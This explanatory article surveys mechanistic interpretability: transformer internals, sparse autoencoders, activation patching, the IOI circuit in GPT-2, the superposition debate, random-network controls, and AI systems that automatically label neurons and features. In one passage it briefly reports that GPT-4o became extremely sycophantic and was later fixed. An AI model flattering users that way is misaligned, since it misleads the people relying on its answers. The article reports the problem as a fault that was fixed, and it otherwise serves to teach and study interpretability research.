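# Automating interpretability research with AI, and testing the explanations it produces

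## What is inside a trained network, and how do people work out what it does?

Interpretability research tries to work out what trained neural networks compute and why they behave as they do. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, and nobody decides what each one will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks inside the network for the computation behind a behaviour. Researchers have done most of this work by hand, but they now give some of it to AI models, which write descriptions of a network's parts and, in some systems, choose and run their own experiments. A description can be plausible but wrong, so anyone who automates the work also needs a way to test the results.

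### From text to activations

The subject model, meaning the network under study, is usually a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. From then on it holds one vector per token position and changes it layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Both read the residual stream and add their output back to it. If h is the residual stream before a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes:

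h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Components only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the starting vectors plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers can therefore split a computation into contributions from single components, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and from every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better get more weight, and the head is said to "attend to" those with large weights. The head then computes a weighted sum of information from these positions and writes it to the current position. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of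 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each number in the middle list is the activation of one neuron. "Activation" can also mean any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes internally while processing an input.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

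### Neurons, features and circuits

Reading a trained network one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), neurons that correspond cleanly to one concept seemed rare in large language models, though researchers disagree about how polysemantic neurons really are.

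That work also provided the best-known explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. These directions are called features. One of the toy networks had to store five features in two dimensions. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one direction also picks up about 0.31 of the value along each neighbouring direction. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, because neighbouring features are then rarely active together.

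Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing work in which such neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If features do overlap in this way, researchers need a tool to pull them apart, and the most common one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, small network that they train on activations recorded from the subject model, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) did in an early application to language models. For an activation vector h, the SAE computes:

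z = f(E h + b) (encode)

ĥ = D z + c (decode)

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. The function f is nonlinear; a common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than h and has one entry per feature, and each column of D is a feature's direction. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z, so most entries end up at zero. This rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

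This procedure doesn't name the features, so someone has to look at the inputs that strongly activate a feature and guess the concept. The rewriting also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

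A feature or neuron is a unit at one place in the network. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, which is the set of components and connections that together produce it. The components can be attention heads, MLPs, neurons or SAE features.

### Four basic tools

Ablation means switching off a component to see how the output changes. The simplest version sets the component's activation to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to use the component's average activation over many inputs, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

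Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves the activations, runs it on an altered prompt and records the output, and then runs the altered prompt again with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If this restores the clean answer, that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The test doesn't detect components that handle only what the prompts have in common. For example, a swap between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" can find the parts that handle the landmark, but not the parts that register that the sentence is in English.

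The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the altered prompt and 2.0 after patching. The patch has recovered 3.0 of the 4.0 points that separate the two prompts:

(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75

The component restores 75% of the effect. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the altered prompt into the clean one, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring the clean answer shows that a component is sufficient to bring it back, while breaking the answer shows that the component is necessary. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, restoring A alone won't bring it back, but breaking either one will disrupt it.

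The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the network stopped there. Repeating this at each layer gives the researcher a list of likely next tokens per layer and shows roughly where the final answer emerges. Because the method reads activations without changing them, it doesn't show whether a token on the list plays any part in the computation. Middle layers may also hold information in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode correctly.

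Steering adds a direction v to the model's activations h as it generates text, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to get a direction for refusal is to subtract the average activations on prompts the model answers from the average on prompts it refuses. If adding v makes the model refuse more, v has a causal influence on refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not explain how refusal works, since adding v may disturb several features at once.

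### A circuit worked out by hand

Explaining a network's behaviour involves three tasks: locating the parts that matter, describing what they do, and checking that description. These tasks are easy to confuse. A patching experiment may show that an attention head matters a great deal without showing what it does, and a convincing account of what it does may be false. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work in much the same way, and regret how often the field has treated hypotheses as conclusions.

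Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did all three jobs for one small behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out any that occurs twice and giving the remaining one. The team wanted to know whether the network did something similar.

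They worked backwards from the output, mainly using path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one component passes directly to another. For each head in turn, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with the one it makes on a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three late heads, this sharply reduced the logit difference. From the last position, these heads gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three heads "name mover heads".

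But why do the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John"? Path patching into their queries turned up four earlier heads, and when the team patched these, the name movers' attention shifted towards the first "John". The four heads attend from the last position to the second "John", and pass on both which name is repeated and where it first occurred. The team then patched in outputs from sentences in which one or both of these signals were wrong. Let P be 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Let T be 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. The results fit a simple sum:

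logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so "John" now had the higher logit. Position evidently affects the logit difference more than the name itself does.

A further step back, the team found the heads that detect the repetition. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

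| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
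| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over when the name movers are switched off |

The backup heads surprised the team. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. That ablation alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter. It is unclear why the model has backups, but the team guesses that training with dropout, which disables random parts of the network, rewarded spare capacity.

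To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues first ablated every head outside it. The remaining heads scored within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. This agreement is called faithfulness, and it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, within 0.1. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether their scores still match. They did when the team removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets, the scores differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the entire effect, so the circuit is missing something that the model uses.

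The account did yield a correct prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it prefer the wrong name more often. The team added a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one in which John hands something over, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. They also did not explain the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first layer is removed.

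Much of this depended on people looking closely at individual heads. Zhang and Nanda searched for the same circuit by patching one head at a time, scoring the results by logit difference and flagging the outliers. They found only one of the three name movers, and concluded that a full discovery needs both path patching and extensive manual inspection. Programs now do part of the search for relevant heads. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) take the list of heads as given and have an AI model work out what each one does. They use the human account of IOI as one of the reference answers.

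## Why is this work still done case by case?

Wang and colleagues explained how one small model handles one sentence pattern. Someone who wants to explain a different behaviour can reuse their tools, but has to decide again which parts of the network to look at, what kind of description to aim for and how much checking is enough. Researchers don't agree on the answers. This disagreement also makes the work hard to hand over to an AI model, which can run thousands of experiments but needs a definition of what counts as a result.

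### No agreed unit and no agreed explanation

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron does simple arithmetic, but don't understand why this arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see. A list of every multiplication would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone understand that behaviour. A useful explanation has to omit most of the arithmetic, and researchers disagree about what it may omit.

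In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) contrast two views of explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability tend to assume that the network contains one true algorithm. Pragmatists, including Méloux and colleagues, treat an explanation as a model and judge it by whether it helps people predict, manipulate and control the network. The choice between these views affects when a researcher can stop. A pragmatist might settle for the IOI circuit because it yielded a correct prediction, while someone who wants the true algorithm would have to continue because the MLPs are still unexplained.

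Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network to explain. Neurons and SAE features are the main candidates, but *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons are a worse basis for explanation than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. With circuits, researchers also have to decide where each one ends. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, recalls treating this as a detail to formalize later, but now considers it the central problem.

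### Intuition and chosen examples

Without a common standard, researchers have often judged a method by whether its output looks right to them. Räuker, Ho, Casper and Hadfield-Menell criticised this habit in their 2022 survey, *Toward Transparent AI*, and Casper did so again in a 2023 series of blog posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. They also objected to evaluating methods on a few chosen examples, which show a method at its best but not how often it fails. Casper wanted researchers to try their tools on jobs that an engineer might actually have, such as finding a fault that someone else had planted in a network.

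Potts (2025), however, defends ad hoc work. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He accepts that this analysis may be free-form and rely on intuition, but still counts it as interpretability. One of his examples is how transformers track word order. Early versions labelled each token with its absolute position in the text. Researchers studied where this failed and devised other schemes, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Another example is OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions.

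Potts makes a good case that loose methods can produce real improvements. But both of his examples ended with a test that did not depend on the analysis and would have exposed a bad one. In one, the model could handle longer text, and in the other, GPT-4o stopped flattering people. A researcher who labels a neuron "legal language" has no such test. The GPT-4o case is also a weak example for mechanistic interpretability because, as Potts says, no circuit or set of activations is publicly known to have played any part in it. He wants the field to stay "creative, chaotic" and also to do much deeper theoretical work.

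### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the fish's brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations. A brain scan covers a huge number of small regions, so testing each one separately will produce some hits by chance. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for this.

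Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability produces false findings like the brain activity that a scanning study appeared to detect in a dead salmon. They gave BERT, an early language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. Then they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components of these activations correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, also predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not seen more accurately than chance.

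A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "dreadful". But the network doesn't use this information, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network "represents sentiment".

Other methods have the same weakness. Heap and colleagues, cited by Méloux and colleagues, trained SAEs on random transformers and got features that looked interpretable. Some researchers studying toy models have found several incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Experiments that intervene on the network also have this weakness. Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods for matching a network to an algorithm chosen in advance can, in general, find a match in a random network.

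The simplest remedy is a control. The researcher gives the same architecture random weights, applies the same method, and checks whether the trained network's result stands out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe reads sentiment from a trained network with 80% accuracy, and that the researcher repeats the procedure on 99 random copies. If 10 of the copies also reach 80%, the chance of a result this good from a network that has learned nothing is about

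(10 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.11

and the finding is weak. If none of them do, the figure is 0.01. When Méloux and colleagues applied a test of this kind to probing, it removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

They nevertheless call this "a very low bar". Beating a random network shows that training made a difference, and leaves open which of several explanations is right. In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameter values always lead to different distributions of data:

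θ ≠ θ′ ⇒ P(data | θ) ≠ P(data | θ′)

When this condition fails, more data of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues think that many questions in interpretability fail it, for two reasons. Several explanations may fit the same observations equally well. The network may also contain several mechanisms, each of which is enough to produce the behaviour. GPT-2 small's backup name movers are an example of the second. If many explanations fit, the one a researcher finds depends on the dataset, settings and method, and may not hold on new inputs.

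Méloux and colleagues' fuller remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions about interventions the explanation should answer, compare it with serious rival explanations and a random network, and report how uncertain they are. So far this is only a sketch, and Méloux and colleagues admit that identifiability remains an analogy until someone states interpretability questions as formal statistical problems. Most of their evidence comes from other people's papers. It shows that many popular methods can produce false findings, which is a good reason to demand controls, but it doesn't show how many published findings are false.

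### The case for superposition

The longest-running disagreement is over whether neurons are the right unit to study. If the superposition hypothesis is right, they are not, and researchers have to separate a network's overlapping features before they can study it.

The best-known evidence from a language model comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, published a year after *Toy Models of Superposition*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. These included features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, most of which the researchers could not see in single neurons. A human evaluator, who did not know which were features and which were neurons, scored the features as much more interpretable than the neurons, which had a median score of 0 out of 14.

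The scores show that the features are easier to read, but they are weaker evidence that the model computes with them. An SAE with thousands of slots tends to fill them, and Heap's results mean that a feature can look interpretable without the network having learned it. If the layer does use those 4,000 features, it holds about eight times as many concepts as it has neurons, as superposition predicts.

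Polysemantic neurons, as Barez and colleagues pointed out, don't prove superposition either, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes one way to get them without it. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores two concepts, A and B, in this way:

neuron 1 = (A + B) / √2

neuron 2 = (A − B) / √2

Both neurons respond to both concepts. But there are as many neurons as concepts, and the two concepts' directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere with each other.

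### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On October 15, 2026, Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, said he had misread the early evidence for superposition that he had helped find. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that a network's own neurons are mostly legible and that researchers can study them directly. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

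Part of Cammarata's case concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier in which he and others did much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to them. He now blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judges 99–100% of the last layer's neurons to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones stood for broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a large one has many for particular kinds of car. If networks resorted to superposition when they ran out of room, neurons in the small versions should have mixed unrelated concepts instead.

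Cammarata also reinterprets the original example of superposition, which he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons, and they assumed later neurons would read it back out. Cammarata now says nothing reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the same shape.

For language models, he reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it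 yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata himself warns against relying on these percentages. They depend on how far into the weak activations the auditor looks, since a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. They also depend on what counts as one thing, such as whether the auditor groups similar idioms in two languages. Tools can make a neuron look messier than it is. One tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small. He included an overall figure partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

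A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as "related". The link is obvious once someone knows that a neuron went from "diy" to "do it yourself". But a person looking for a link between two topics can often find one, so a fair test needs a control, such as having the same auditor judge random mixtures of neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), does include random-direction baselines.

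### The objections

The essay drew attention well beyond the field, and some prominent researchers were unimpressed. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three of their reactions. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), he also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. Nanda's team had already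 moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical tasks, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata is counting the neurons whose function he can name. Someone could name the function of every neuron in a model and still be unable to say how a million of them together produce an answer. Cammarata partly concedes this, saying that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

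### Looking at what neurons write

A different argument for neurons appeared a month later. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, suggest that researchers have been looking at the wrong end of the neuron. Most descriptions cover the inputs that make it fire. But a neuron also has an effect, which is to add a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation:

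MLP(h) = a₁(h) w₁ + a₂(h) w₂ + … + aₙ(h) wₙ

The activations a₁ to aₙ change with the input h, but the output vectors w₁ to wₙ stay fixed. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, adds "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, this neuron mixes computer security with the Bible. An automated description of those inputs didn't mention the neuron's one simple effect on the output, which is to add "John".

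Shone and Dunlap used this approach, together with experiments in which they switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, to revisit three standard objections:

| Objection to neurons | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| A single neuron fires on unrelated inputs | A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
| Concepts change form from one layer to the next | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
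| Facts are spread over many neurons | It usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent related concepts |

The first result concerns what a neuron writes on a given input, so it doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. The "John" neuron passes even though it fires on unrelated inputs, and a full explanation would still have to cover why it fires on both. The third result is encouraging for reading facts out of a network, but the explanation of a single fact will have many parts.

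### Scale, and what each view means for automation

Many parts are a problem for people working by hand. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, and current models use vastly more components on every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need. For each token, the test keeps the neurons with the strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. The question is how many must stay if the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, is to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

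| Model family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one neuron per minute, a person would take more than two years of full-time work to understand the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token. This overstates the work for any one behaviour, because a circuit for it may need far fewer neurons, and the same neurons will recur on other tokens. Despite its title, the post doesn't test whether each neuron has one job. inneratom-ai has promised a separate labelling study for that. Even if Cammarata's figures are right, much work remains. The largest Gemma 3 model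 has about 1.3 million neurons with two poles each, so if 2–4% of the poles resisted explanation, some 50,000 to 100,000 would be left unexplained.

The dispute over units matters most for automation, since nobody will do this work by hand. If the superposition hypothesis is right, somebody first has to train an SAE or a similar tool on the subject model. The AI then labels that tool's features. The tool only approximates the subject model, so anything it leaves out or adds carries over into the labels. The list of features also depends on which SAE is used, so two teams may explain different things.

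If neurons will do, this step is unnecessary. Neurons come with the model and are the same for everyone, so an AI can start studying them at once. Cammarata wants researchers to run experiments on them "at agentic scale". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so using neurons needn't make circuits more complicated. They also built an automated pipeline that traces circuits through neurons. But the critics' point still applies. Labelling units is the easiest part of the job to automate, and if Potts and Hilton are right, most of the difficulty lies in working out how the units combine.

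There is some early evidence on how much an AI can do with labelled neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked neurons with either a simple similarity search or an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, which chose them based on what made each neuron fire and what it contributed to the output. Without further training, using these neurons to detect harmful text generally worked better than a keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer the models' behaviour worked about as well as trained methods.

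## How does an AI model describe what a neuron or feature does?

Labelling neurons and features may be the easiest part of interpretability to automate, but a small language model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and an SAE can have millions of features. An AI model called the explainer writes the labels. In the earliest systems, it gets a batch of texts selected by people and writes a short description of what the texts have in common. In more recent systems, it chooses its own experiments, writes its own test inputs, and changes the description when the results contradict it.

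### A fixed procedure

Most of these systems descend from the work of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. At OpenAI, they had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the steps for each neuron:

1. Run the subject model on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly.
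2. Show these texts to GPT-4, with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give only the description to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of texts.
4. Score the description by how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones.

One finished description reads "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*.

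In its summary of the paper, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people, and scores fell as the subject model got larger. Cammarata, who had the original idea for the project, now says that it found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

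A score may be low because the explainer missed the pattern, the simulator misapplied a good description, or the neuron does something that no short sentence covers. To address the last possibility, Bills and colleagues searched for directions in activation space that were easier to describe than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated. In the layer they used for comparison, these directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons. GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions much better than it described neurons. But the search selected directions for being easy to describe, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them.

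Two other findings from the project influenced later work. First, scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its own description and then revised it based on the neuron's activations on them. Agents now do a more extensive version of this. Second, a high score was only weak evidence that a description was accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates even among the descriptions in which the method was most confident.

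Researchers still use the basic method, usually with an easier test at the end. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) presents a network designed to be readable. To check this, the team had GPT-4o mini describe 100 random neurons, each from the texts that activated it most strongly. The model then used each description to sort 20 new texts into ten on which the neuron fired and ten on which it did not. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

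### Which examples the explainer sees

SAEs made the labelling job much larger. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) at the research group EleutherAI built an open-source pipeline for it. They ran the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded when each feature fired. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed after each passage. Describing a million features this way would cost $200.

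The explainer model bases its description on the passages it is given, so the choice of passages matters. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, they got concise descriptions that fitted those passages but missed much of the feature's other activity. Random sampling covered more of that activity but sometimes captured the strongest cases less well. Taking equal numbers of passages from each tenth of the activation range could produce descriptions too broad to mean anything. Because no sampling method is neutral, Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron, which responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, could get a different label under each one.

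Some features give the explainer few or no examples to work from. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features never fired in the 10 million tokens, and another 15% fired at most 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Passages of 32 tokens are also too short to show a pattern that spans several paragraphs, and Paulo and colleagues left such features for later work.

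EleutherAI's pipeline is now a software library called Delphi. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's *Automating interpretability with agents*, the pair checked its labels for 50 features of a smaller Gemma model by hand. The explainer was Claude Haiku 4.5. They judged that 19 of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed:

| Fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 |
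| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". Another label used 89 words to list days of the week and times of day, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. The sample is small and comes from a single layer, and Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria themselves. Still, anyone can see these faults by comparing a label with the feature, and a newer explainer had not eliminated them.

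### Training a better explainer

The research lab Transluce kept to neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model are a little more complicated than those in GPT-2. Each one reads the residual stream z through two lists of weights and multiplies the results:

activation = SiLU(w₁ · z) × (w₂ · z)

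SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A neuron's activation can be negative because the second factor can be negative. One neuron's strongest positive activations came from texts about the eastern Sierra and the east coast, while its strongest negative ones came from texts about the Pacific Northwest and Puget Sound. Choi and colleagues therefore wrote two descriptions per neuron, one for each sign.

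The team's main improvement was to generate many descriptions and keep the best, since descriptions based on the same kind of evidence can vary widely in quality. For one neuron, one attempt produced "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01. Another listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The average score of the best description rose quickly with the first few extra attempts, then more slowly. It followed a power law closely enough that the team could use the first 25 attempts to predict the results for up to 50.

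GPT-4 was too expensive for scoring so many candidates, so the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict a neuron's activation on every token of a text, given a description of the neuron. They then had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, picked the highest-scoring ones, and trained GPT-4o mini to produce descriptions like those directly. Without this training, GPT-4o mini needed about 150 attempts to match the trained version's results with 50. For the final database, the trained explainer made 25 attempts at each description. The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

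Choi and colleagues also compared the explainer with a member of their team, the best of four experts they had tried. The expert described 100 neurons in six hours and could rewrite each description to raise its score. The explainer averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55, and the explainer did better on 75 of the 100 neurons. But the simulator that scored the descriptions had been trained on descriptions from a similar explainer, which could have favoured the explainer. When the team used a larger Llama model without that training, the explainer still did better, but by less. It averaged 0.38 to the expert's 0.34 and won on 65 neurons. Both comparisons mostly used texts that activate the neuron strongly, so they give little evidence about how well the descriptions fit the rest of its behaviour.

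Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering, or giving it more worked examples, made the descriptions worse. The team suspects that both changes made its attempts more alike. If so, much of the gain came from generating varied attempts and using a score to choose among them.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

In 2023, OpenAI noted that its method describes what makes a neuron fire, which may not show what the neuron does. A neuron that fires on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the description would be the same in both cases. Transluce's labels have the same limit. The automated description that omitted "John" in Shone and Dunlap's example was a Transluce label.

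Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature if its effect on the model's writing is easy to put into words. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words to do with reputation. It activates in any context where such a word is likely to come next. To describe those contexts, the explainer would have to reproduce much of the subject model's reasoning about what comes next. This gets harder as the subject model becomes more capable, but the feature's effect on the output may stay simple. Describing that effect also gives causal evidence, which is useful to anyone who wants to steer the model.

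An explainer can get at the effect in two ways. The cheap one is to multiply the feature's direction v by the unembedding matrix U, as the logit lens does with a whole activation. If a researcher adds the feature with strength α, then, leaving out rescaling and anything that later layers do with it,

change in logits ≈ α U v

The tokens with the largest values in U v are the ones the feature promotes directly, and the explainer can describe that list. The list can be misleading for a feature in an early layer, which may affect the output mostly through later components. Another method, which takes more compute, is to steer the model with the feature and have the explainer compare the resulting text with ordinary output.

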